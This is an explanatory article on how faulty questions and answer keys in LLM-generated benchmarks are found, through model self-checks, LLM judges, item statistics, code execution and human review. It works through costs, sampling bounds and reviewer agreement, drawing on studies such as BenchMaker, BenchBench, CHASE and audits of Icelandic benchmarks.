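BenchMaker's generator writes the question, the reasoning and the answer in turn, checks its own work for errors after each step, and starts again if it finds one. It then answers the finished question several times. If its most frequent answer differs from the answer key, it compares the reasoning behind the two answers and chooses between them.

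When GPT-4o mini generated mathematics questions, a score for the correctness of answer keys rose from 0.660 to 0.928 with the stepwise checks and to 0.987 with the comparison of answers, on a scale where the human-written MATH benchmark scores 1. Having the model review and repair finished items produced only small gains in mathematics and hardly any in language understanding.

The score comes from another model, o3-mini, which has a bias of its own. The researchers assumed that all the MATH problems it judged were correct, but it gave the harder ones lower marks for correctness. It wrote longer analyses of harder problems, and apparently was more likely to make a mistake in a longer analysis. When the researchers held the length of the analysis constant, difficulty made no significant difference to the marks. They therefore adjust each benchmark's average score for length. This makes comparisons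 between benchmarks fairer, but a builder who uses the scores to accept or reject individual items would still lose more of the hard ones.

The researchers also read 80 finished BenchMaker items themselves and found 6 faulty ones, 3 with wrong answer keys and 3 with confusing questions. The judge flagged 5 items, including 3 of those 6. The published paper names o3-mini as the judge, but the preprint gives the same counts for Qwen-Plus, so it is unclear which model the result describes.

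On these figures, the judge catches half of the faulty items (3 of 6) and wrongly flags 2.7% of the sound ones (2 of 74). The table applies both rates to 1,000 items of which 10% are faulty.

| | Judge rejects | Judge keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Sound items | 24 | 876 | 900 |
| All items | 74 | 926 | 1,000 |

About 5% of the remaining items are faulty (50 of 926), and a third of the rejected items are sound. A second judge with the same error rates would halve the number of faulty items again only if it tended to catch faults the first one missed.

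These rates are very uncertain because they rest on so few cases. The judge caught 3 of 6 faulty items, which is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 12% to 88%. About 9% of the kept items would be faulty at the low end of that range, and about 1% at the high end. The number of sound items lost could be anywhere from 3 to 85. The 80 items had already been through BenchMaker's own checks, so their faults may have been harder to spot than those in raw output. The 2 items that only the judge flagged may also have had faults that the readers missed.

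Yuan and colleagues argue that the remaining wrong keys need not change which of two models scores higher. If a share K of the keys are wrong, and both models match the wrong keys equally often, the expected difference between their scores is (1 − K) times the true difference, so the better model still tends to score higher. But the smaller difference is harder to detect, and with 10% wrong keys a test needs nearly a quarter more items to detect it as reliably. The argument fails if one of the two models is the generator or shares its mistakes.

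### When only models check the checkers

Some builders rely on LLM judges for the final audit as well. For *SPM-Bench*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write 2,703 questions about microscope images from physics papers, and used another model to criticise each question and request revisions. For the audit, four leading models rated 200 questions from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, options, correctness of the answer and overall quality. The paper calls the results "strong evidence" that the questions are of near-expert quality.

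The stated average is 4.08, but the four models' averages (4.10, 3.86, 4.47 and 4.71) give 4.29. Readers can't tell from an average rating how many keys are wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the answers an average of 4.12 for correctness. It could have given most answers a 4, which would suggest slight reservations, or given 78% of them a 5 and the other 22% a 1, which would mean that more than a fifth of the keys were wrong.

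GPT-5.5, the harshest of the four raters, also had the lowest score on the benchmark by the paper's main measure, at 0.594 compared with 0.814 for the older GPT-5.2. Xiao and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 may have become more cautious. It may instead have lost points because some answer keys were wrong or some questions were unclear. An expert could have settled this by reading the questions it failed, but the audit involved no people.

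### A panel of models and item statistics

If many models answer every question, a benchmark builder can examine the pattern of results as well as individual answers. One sign of a wrong answer key is negative discrimination, which means that models with high overall scores get the question right less often than models with low scores. The evidence is stronger if most of the models agree on a different answer. This method catches faults that a single checker would miss, but it doesn't catch mistakes that most of the models share.

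Item statistics are also unreliable when the panel of models is small. With ten models, an item whose true discrimination is 0.25 will have a negative estimate roughly a quarter of the time. Deleting every item with a negative estimate would therefore remove many sound ones.

*BenchBench* is the most extensive test of this kind of filtering. It starts from four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. A "domain card" for each benchmark lists its topics, typical terms, and requirements for language and images, and includes a few sample questions. Six models then write new tests from the cards, joined by two more for the English computer science test. Quotas set the mix of topics, formats and five difficulty levels, and the share of deliberately tricky questions. If a batch leaves a quota unfilled, the model writes more questions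 of that type.

At least ten models answer every question. A program scores most of the answers, and an LLM judge grades the 22% that a program can't. For some of the items, a separate judge reads the question, the answer key and a few models' answers, then labels the item clean, ambiguous, badly posed or wrongly keyed. Across nine combinations of subject, language and use of images, these checks cut the number of items from 16,669 to 14,893, a loss of 10.7%.

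For each main generator, the table shows the share of items that the checks rejected and the average discrimination of the remaining items that a program could score.

| Generator | Rejected (%) | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8 | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9 | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6 | 0.209 |
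| Qwen3-Next | 14.1 | 0.189 |

The rejection rates are more useful for comparing generators than as exact figures, because they don't fully match the totals. The English computer science test lost 14.2% of its items, but no generator has a rejection rate above 10.4%. The rates also depend on subject and language. The checks rejected 6.4% of Llama's computer science questions in English and 23.9% of those in Chinese. Qwen's remaining questions had the lowest discrimination overall but the highest in Chinese computer science.

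The correlation between the two columns is −0.62, which is weak evidence that generators with more rejected items also write less informative items among those that pass. With only six generators, a correlation that strong would arise by chance nearly one time in five, and without GPT-5 mini it weakens to −0.15. If the relationship is real, which is plausible, a high rejection rate would be a sign that the remaining items are also poor, since the filter would have removed only the worst ones.

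A model's skill at answering questions correlated only moderately with the quality of the tests it wrote (rank correlation 0.37). The generated tests were also fairly easy. On average, the panel correctly answered 81–86% of each generator's questions.

Filtering did not guarantee a stable ranking either. The study used Kendall's tau to compare each generated test's ranking of the panel with a reference ranking, and agreement varied sharply by subject and language. The reference could be a consensus of the generated tests themselves, in which case agreement would show that the tests are consistent with one another but not that they match a human-written test.

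The modest family effects went in both directions. In English computer science, the GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions from their own family than on other questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.1 points lower on its own and the Qwen models 3.1 points lower on theirs. These differences are not adjusted for question difficulty. The whole panel scored about 4 points lower on Qwen's questions than on the others, so the Qwen models may have had a slight advantage on them. Claude's questions were about 3 points harder than the rest, which explains only part of its lower score.

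Finally, two people independently checked a sample of 150 items, 25 from each of the six main generators. Both completed their ratings for 146 items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 (3.4%). They gave the same verdict on 97.3% of the items, mostly because they both passed nearly everything, and they must have agreed on only one of the 5 flagged items. They agreed about ambiguity less than would be expected by chance.

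The sample deliberately included items of different apparent quality, so 3.4% is not an estimate of the faults left after filtering. The audit also does not report how many of the rejected items the two people considered sound. The audit found too few flaws to show whether the generators with the most rejected items also had the most fatal flaws.

### Running the answer

For some subjects, a program can compute the answer or run the reference solution. This is the strictest automatic check because it doesn't rely on a model to judge the answer. CHASE uses it for programming problems in which a model has to add a function to existing code. The generator writes the description, a correct solution and up to ten test programs. CHASE keeps the problem only if at least one test runs and the solution passes it. A different model also writes a solution from the description, which has to behave like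 the original.

Of 1,000 candidate problems about algorithms, 290 passed automatic filtering, as did 300 of 1,000 about preparing data. The language model that checked the Java bugs in *RXSynth* accepted 87% of them, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Running the code catches crashes and wrong results, but it can't establish that the tests check the right thing. The same generator writes the solution and the tests, so it can misread the task in the same way in both. It also has ten attempts, which give it ten chances to write a test that its faulty solution passes. Patel and colleagues read 100 of the finished programming problems and found 3 whose solutions did not match the description. The checks also discard sound problems when they are too hard for the second model or when the generator never writes a working test.

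Checking the calculation in a word problem has the same limit. A program that halves €40 will confirm the answer key's €20 in the railway question whether the ticket is a single or a return, because it checks only the arithmetic and the fault is in the question. Many subjects have no code or calculation to run. For CHASE's third benchmark, which asks questions about sets of documents, models had to do all the checking, and 6 of 100 items were still faulty. In one of them, the checking model overlooked a relevant fact that was in a document but missing from the key.

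Repeated checking is cheap compared with paying people, but it makes generation much more expensive. CHASE cost about 15 cents in model fees per finished document question, 30 cents per programming problem and 8 cents per arithmetic problem, while BenchMaker cost about half a cent per item. Much of the money was spent on output that the checks rejected. For arithmetic, the generator made about 100,000 attempts to extend problems, which yielded about 1,500 finished ones. This would take 200 hours if the steps ran one after another. Developing the three procedures and running the other experiments added more than $1,000.

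### Hard questions and broken ones

A model may fail an item because the question is hard or because the key is wrong, and a filter that checks only whether models agree with the key can't distinguish the two. It therefore rejects hard questions most often. In *BenchBench*, the rejection rate rises with the difficulty that the generator intended.

| Intended difficulty | Items generated | Rejected (%) |
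|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 2,272 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4,072 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 5,350 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 3,421 | 16.0 |
| 5 (hardest) | 1,554 | 19.9 |

The checks also removed 18.5% of the deliberately tricky questions, compared with 8.1% of the standard ones. Hard questions probably contain more faults, because longer reasoning gives the generator more chances to make a mistake, so these figures don't show how many valid questions were lost. But filtering still changes the mix of questions that the quotas were meant to set. A builder who wants a fifth of the finished test to be very hard has to generate a larger share of very hard questions, or apply the quotas again after filtering.

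Similarly, the 21 models tested on BenchMaker's hardest group of mathematics questions failed 54.8% of them before its two checks and 43.4% after. Yuan and colleagues think the rate fell because some correct answers had been marked as errors when the answer keys were wrong. The checks may also have led the generator to abandon hard questions, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Gill and colleagues suspected that the checks in their CondaQA and DROP study had a similar effect on question difficulty.

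Further steps to make BenchMaker's generator write harder questions raised the failure rate to 65.0%, but lowered the score for correct answer keys from 0.987 to 0.922. Some of the apparent gain in difficulty may therefore come from wrong keys. BenchMaker estimates an item's difficulty by how often the generator's repeated answers differ from the key, which is also its main sign that the key is wrong. It then uses the items rated most difficult as examples for generating harder ones.

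*HeurekaBench* and some other benchmarks filter in the opposite direction, removing questions that models can solve. This raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and that a model solves 80% of the 970 sound items (776) but never matches a wrong key. If the builder discards three-quarters of the solved items, 418 remain, including all 30 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 7%. CHASE discarded about three-quarters of the arithmetic problems that GPT-4o mini solved, so some of its 7 errors in 100 may come from this step rather than from weak checking.

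Patel and colleagues propose a rule that uses the models' answers, not just whether they match the key. Each question is answered by several models that didn't help write the questions and won't be ranked on them. The builder keeps a question if at least two models give the keyed answer and the others don't agree on a different one. If most agree on a different answer, the builder discards the question. If the answers are scattered and none matches the key, the question may be hard, ambiguous or wrongly keyed, and a person has to read it.

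## What manual verification costs and what a checked sample can show

People have to read the questions that automatic checks can't settle, and ideally some of those that passed as well. The cost is a simple product:

cost = items × reviewers per item × hours per review × hourly wage.

Suppose a builder has 2,000 generated questions, wants three people to read each one, allows five minutes per reading and pays $60 an hour. The 6,000 readings would take 500 hours and cost $30,000, or $15 per question. Generating the questions would cost about $10 at BenchMaker's rate of half a cent each. Checking a random sample of 150 questions in the same way would cost $2,250.

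Cheaper models can reduce only the $10. The builder also pays reviewers to read the questions they reject, so if they reject half, each question in the finished test costs $30 to check.

### What builders report paying

*KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Korean law whose questions GPT-4o wrote. Checks by a language model cut 3,035 drafts to 816, and the researchers gave 280 of these to law graduates and students. One expert revised each question and three experts then rated it, which left 226. Each expert received about $75 for revising 20 questions and rating 60. At that rate, the 280 revisions and 840 ratings cost 14 payments, or about $1,050 at most, which is less than $5 per finished question.

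The cost was low because the researchers based the payment on their own estimate of 2.5 hours for 80 questions, or under two minutes each. If the experts took five minutes per question, they earned about $11 an hour instead of $30.

Other projects report very different speeds. For *LexPilot* (2026), two legal experts each reviewed 800 requests for legal advice in 15 hours, but only had to decide whether each request was complete. Validators for *MRMR* (2025), a test of searching through text and images, took four minutes per question. In *ORCA* (2026), which tests the translation of data-science code, verification took 15 minutes for a short task and an hour for a whole project. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, planned for two physicians to spend 15 minutes each reviewing a case. It paid physicians about 860,000 yen to write and review 80 cases, while the study's commercial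 model fees were $60.

The table shows what three reviewers for 2,000 items would cost at each project's speed and pay, at 150 yen to the dollar.

| Benchmark | Minutes per review | Hourly pay | Cost of 6,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | 1.1 | $15 | $1,700 |
| *MRMR* | 4 | $7 | $2,800 |
| *KoBLEX* | 1.9 | $30 | $5,600 |
| *ORCA*, short tasks | 15 | $24 | $36,000 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | 15 | $72 | $108,000 |
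| *ORCA*, whole projects | 60 | $24 | $144,000 |

The $30,000 estimate is therefore too high for simple judgements and too low for work that needs a doctor or a full test of the code. The assumed wage is reasonable for experts. *DLawBench* (2026) paid legal experts about $40–60 an hour for validation, and *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) priced clinicians' time at $100 an hour. In the clinical study, a clinician took 17.7 minutes to write a marking guide, which cost $29.50, while a model-written guide cost 2 cents.

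Some reported costs are low because people worked for little or no pay. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) spent about $2,500 on 455 hours of checking, some of it by volunteers. At $60 an hour, the same work would have cost $27,300, even though people reviewed only the cases that automatic checks left unresolved.

Review was quick in some early projects too. *Benchmarking Data Science Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reported 20 hours of human work on problems drafted by GPT-4, and people revised every problem at least once. It isn't clear whether the 20 hours cover one of the paper's benchmarks or all four, but either way the average is at most three minutes per problem.

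### What a sample can prove

If a share p of all items is faulty, a random sample of n items contains no faults with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce such a sample only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Gill and colleagues found all 16 DROP questions in their sample valid, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 17% on the share of invalid questions. If a sample of 150 contained no invalid questions, the bound would be 2.0%.

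The next table shows how many items a builder has to check to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below a given limit, and what the checking costs at an assumed $15 per item.

| Limit on the fault rate | Items to check if none is faulty | Cost | Items to check if one is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $435 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | $885 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | $2,235 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | $4,485 | 473 |

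These numbers barely depend on the size of the benchmark, so sampling saves the most on large ones. The builder has to choose the sample size in advance, because almost any benchmark would eventually pass if the builder kept drawing new samples until one was clean. Even a good benchmark can easily fail a strict test. If 0.5% of its items are faulty, a sample of 299 has only a 22% chance of containing no faulty items.

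When a checked sample contains faults, it gives a range for the fault rate. The human audit of *BenchBench* found five faults in 146 items, which is compatible with a fault rate from 1.1% to 7.8%. If the sample had been a simple random one, which it wasn't, the 14,893 items that passed the filters could have included about 160 to 1,160 faulty ones.

A sample also doesn't show which of the unread items are faulty. After a clean sample of 150 from a benchmark of 2,000, as many as 37 of the other 1,850 items could still be faulty. If the sample contains five faults and the builder corrects them, about 60 probably remain in the unread items. Finding them would mean reading all 1,850, which would cost $27,750.

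An overall error rate can include very few checks of the part that matters most. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests whether language models know their own limits, using several sets of tasks and a bank of 5,000 model-written questions. Wang checked 420 automatic labels by hand and found one genuine error, or 0.24%. But 220 of the labels came from an experiment about flawed premises, and only 50, including the error, came from the main experiment on the question bank. One error in 50 is compatible with a rate of up to 11%, which would be more than 500 of the 5,000 questions.

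The audit also seems to have tested the scoring more than the answer keys, because nearly all the disagreements came from a program misreading a model's reply. In the sample from the question bank, seven labels disagreed with Wang's, but the published table explains only six. Five people later labelled 600 items and agreed unanimously on 85.5%, which shows that people apply the labels consistently. The keys depend mainly on agreement between models, since a question stayed in the bank if at least two of three models gave the same answer. The documentation warns that keys may be wrong and advises users to check a sample themselves.

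### When the reviewers are wrong

All these bounds assume that reviewers recognise every fault. A builder can test this by mixing in items whose status is already known. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did so for benchmarks of labelled images, and found that its one annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If f is the share of sound items that a reviewer rejects and m the share of faulty items that the reviewer misses, then

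true fault rate = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f − m).

Correcting for the annotator's error rates raises the estimated share of flawed questions from the observed 3.4% to 4.8%. If the annotator finds no flaws in a sample of 150, the same correction raises the upper limit on that share from 2.0% to 2.8%.

Experts can miss even more when the material is difficult. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports about their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing them. They labelled only 60.8% of these test claims correctly. Four-fifths of the test claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have labelled between 51% and 76% of the errors correctly.

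The specialists did much better when they judged disputes. A model that disagreed with the current label had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. After four rounds with increasingly capable models, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The specialists also had more chances to consider the claims, so the new procedure may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that reviewers would benefit from seeing an argument for a rival answer, where one exists, as well as the answer key.

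Faults also survive repeated review. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used language models to audit a benchmark that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed in several rounds. The creators confirmed 12 defects. In another benchmark, independent experts re-examined 50 tasks and changed the question, the answer or both in 17 of them.

### Why reviewers disagree

Two careful reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same question. One rejects the railway question about a €40 ticket because the ticket might be a return, while another assumes it is a single and approves the question. Reviewers may also differ in what they know about the subject, how they interpret the instructions, or which flaws they consider serious.

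Builders often report the percentage of items on which reviewers agree, but this can be high simply because reviewers approve nearly everything. Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa correct for this:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two people who audited *BenchBench* agreed on whether an item had a fatal flaw 97.3% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.32. Both flagged one item, and only one of them flagged each of four others, which makes 6 flags among 292 ratings. With so few flags, two ratings picked at random would match 96.0% of the time, so alpha is (97.3 − 96.0) / (100 − 96.0), or about 0.32. If half the ratings had been flags, the same 97.3% agreement would have given an alpha of 0.95.

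Alpha is also unstable with so few flags. It would have been 0.56 if the two people had agreed on one more of the five flagged items. The small overlap is more worrying, because it suggests that both people missed flaws. If each flagged three items, each caught only one of the other's three. That catch rate of about a third suggests that the sample contained about nine flaws instead of five. This estimate assumes that every flag was right and that the two people missed flaws independently. When they rated on a five-point scale whether the answer key was correct, their ratings agreed little more than they would by chance (alpha = 0.02).

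*Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) reports a similar gap between raw agreement (88.7%) and kappa (0.194) among three people checking generated software dilemmas. Agreement averaged 94.2% on whether a dilemma contained the intended bias, but 80.8% on whether a short program matched the dilemma's text.

An agreement figure also depends on how agreement is defined. Lee and colleagues report 96% for *KoBLEX*, but they grouped the scores as positive, neutral or negative and counted an item as agreed if at least two of the three experts fell in the same group. Three people rating at random, each giving 80% positive, 15% neutral and 5% negative ratings, would also reach about 96%. It is more informative that all three experts agreed on more than 65% of the questions for each criterion.

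### Faults in wording, coverage and difficulty

Some faults are hard to see however carefully people read. A question such as "A passenger with a €40 single ticket arrives 75 minutes late. What compensation can the passenger claim?" is clear and correct, so a reviewer has no obvious reason to reject it. The reviewer can see that it is unrealistic only by comparing it with the short, incomplete messages that passengers send. Reviewers who judge clarity may even prefer it to a realistic question.

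Omitted topics and question types are even harder to notice. In *KoBLEX*, GPT-4o drafted 357 questions that each required four legal provisions. Four of these questions passed the automatic checks, and none reached the final test. Someone who read the 226 finished questions one by one could approve them all without noticing that the most complex kind was missing. To find such gaps, reviewers need an independent list of topics and question types.

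Reviewers also have trouble judging how difficult a question will be for a model, especially when they can see the answer. Gill and colleagues' questions followed the rules but were often too easy, which became clear only when models answered them. In the example at the start of this section, adding a third reviewer costs $10,000 but doesn't make any of these faults easier to see.

### Checked and unchecked tests in Icelandic

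People who build a test in a language they don't speak can easily publish a faulty one. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined 12 Icelandic tests, some written or translated by people and others by machines. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, read about 10% of each test, up to 250 items. They labelled each of these 1,736 items valid, flawed, or severely flawed. The "severely flawed" label also covered wrong answers and clearly poor machine translation.

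Two of the tests are fairly comparable because language models wrote the questions and answers for both from Icelandic Wikipedia. People checked and corrected the output for IcelandicQA, but not for MultiWikiQA. Fewer than half of the sampled MultiWikiQA items were valid. In one invalid item, the question is which married couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal, although the article is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and mentions no Sigurjón. IcelandicQA was much better but still contained some errors. Different models wrote the two tests, so human checking may not explain the whole difference.

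In a check by MultiWikiQA's developer, crowdworkers rated 150 Icelandic items at about 2.68 out of 3 for fluency. Their instructions were to ignore whether a question was answerable, so many questions could be invalid despite the high rating.

Machine translation produced some of the worst tests. None of the three raters found a valid item among 250 from an Icelandic version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Their alpha was only 0.22 because they disagreed about which items were flawed and which were severely flawed, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion that the test is unusable. In two Claude translations of ARC, a set of American school science questions, 20% and 55% of items were valid. The better version still turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson", apparently because it replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones.

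A claim of human involvement isn't proof of quality. The Belebele paper states that fluent experts translated the reading test without machine translation. Its Icelandic version nevertheless lists the bird "turkey" among a set of places, and relatively few of its items were valid. In contrast, the raters found no severe flaws in the sample from WinoGrande, a test of common sense that people had translated and adapted.

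The raters often knew which tests were machine-made, which could have made them stricter. The differences in quality are large enough to support having native speakers check every test. But the study didn't measure whether the faults change the ranking of models, so it doesn't show how wrong the leaderboards are.

### Choosing which questions to read

Reviewers can start with the most suspicious items instead of reading items at random. Truong and colleagues select these from the results of many models. They make the common assumption that a model's average score summarizes its ability. If so, the chance of a correct answer depends only on that ability and the item's difficulty, and it rises with ability for every item. A model that passes one item is then more likely to pass any other, so success on two items should never be negatively correlated across models.

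For each pair of items, the researchers count how many models pass both (a), only the first (b), only the second (c), or neither (d). The correlation is negative when a × d is smaller than b × c. Suppose these counts are 45, 15, 18 and 2 among 80 models. Then a × d is 90 and b × c is 270, so models that pass one item are less likely to pass the other than models that fail it. The researchers use the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each pass or fail as the result of an underlying continuous ability. They average it over all of an item's pairs, and experts read the 50 items with the lowest averages.

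The experts confirmed faults in 84% of these items (42 of 50) in the benchmark with the highest rate of the nine. Most of the benchmarks consist of exam questions that people wrote, so the result may not carry over to generated ones. Some faults were in the automatic scoring. For example, the correct answer to one GSM8K question was $7, but the program marked "$7.00" as wrong. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had misread the numeral seven as a three, which looks similar in Thai script, and this removed the correct option. The review of GSM8K also found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed, though that revision hadn't looked for scoring faults.

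The 84% is the share of faults among the most suspicious items, so it is a poor estimate of the fault rate in the whole benchmark. GSM8K had 88 known invalid questions in this experiment, so reading 50 items could find at most 57% of them. No single statistic identified them all, and the rate of new discoveries fell quickly further down the list.

The method needs results from many models, which a new benchmark doesn't have yet. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Like other item statistics, the method misses mistakes that most models share and faults common to every item. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't address whether the benchmark's content covers the subject.

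A language model can make a first pass to save the experts time. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 of which were invalid, and reported a precision of 98%. With so few invalid questions, even one false flag would limit precision to about 97%, so the figure may be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. Scoring faults accounted for 93.3% of the invalid questions, and only about two had ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key, so the experiment is weak evidence that a model can find those two kinds of fault.

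Other ways of selecting suspect questions are less precise. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions where most of the models that disagreed with the answer key gave the same answer. An automatic verifier then searched for evidence about 998 of them and classified the key as wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%, with most of the rest uncertain. Two people examined 50 of the verifier's decisions and confirmed 46. Deleting every flagged question would have removed far more sound questions than faulty ones.

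The table compares the options for a benchmark of 2,000 items, 100 of which are faulty. Its figures are based on the assumptions that reviewers recognise 80% of the faulty items they read and that 40% of the items selected for targeted review are faulty.

| Method | Cost of reviewers | Faults found | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 2,000 items | $30,000 | 80 | 20 |
| Read 150 random items | $2,250 | 6 | 94 |
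| Read the 150 most suspicious items | $2,250 | 48 | 52 |

Targeted review removes eight times as many faults as reviewing a random sample of the same size, not counting the cost of running the models. But only the random sample can be used to estimate how common faults are in the whole benchmark.

A builder can correct the suspicious questions and then draw a random sample from the corrected test. Reading 150 suspicious questions and 149 random ones costs about $4,500. If reviewers find no faults in the random sample, the rate of faults they can recognise is probably below 2%. The sample has to come after the corrections because a corrected question can contain a new mistake. Reviewers also shouldn't know which questions were suspicious, since they might read the others less carefully.
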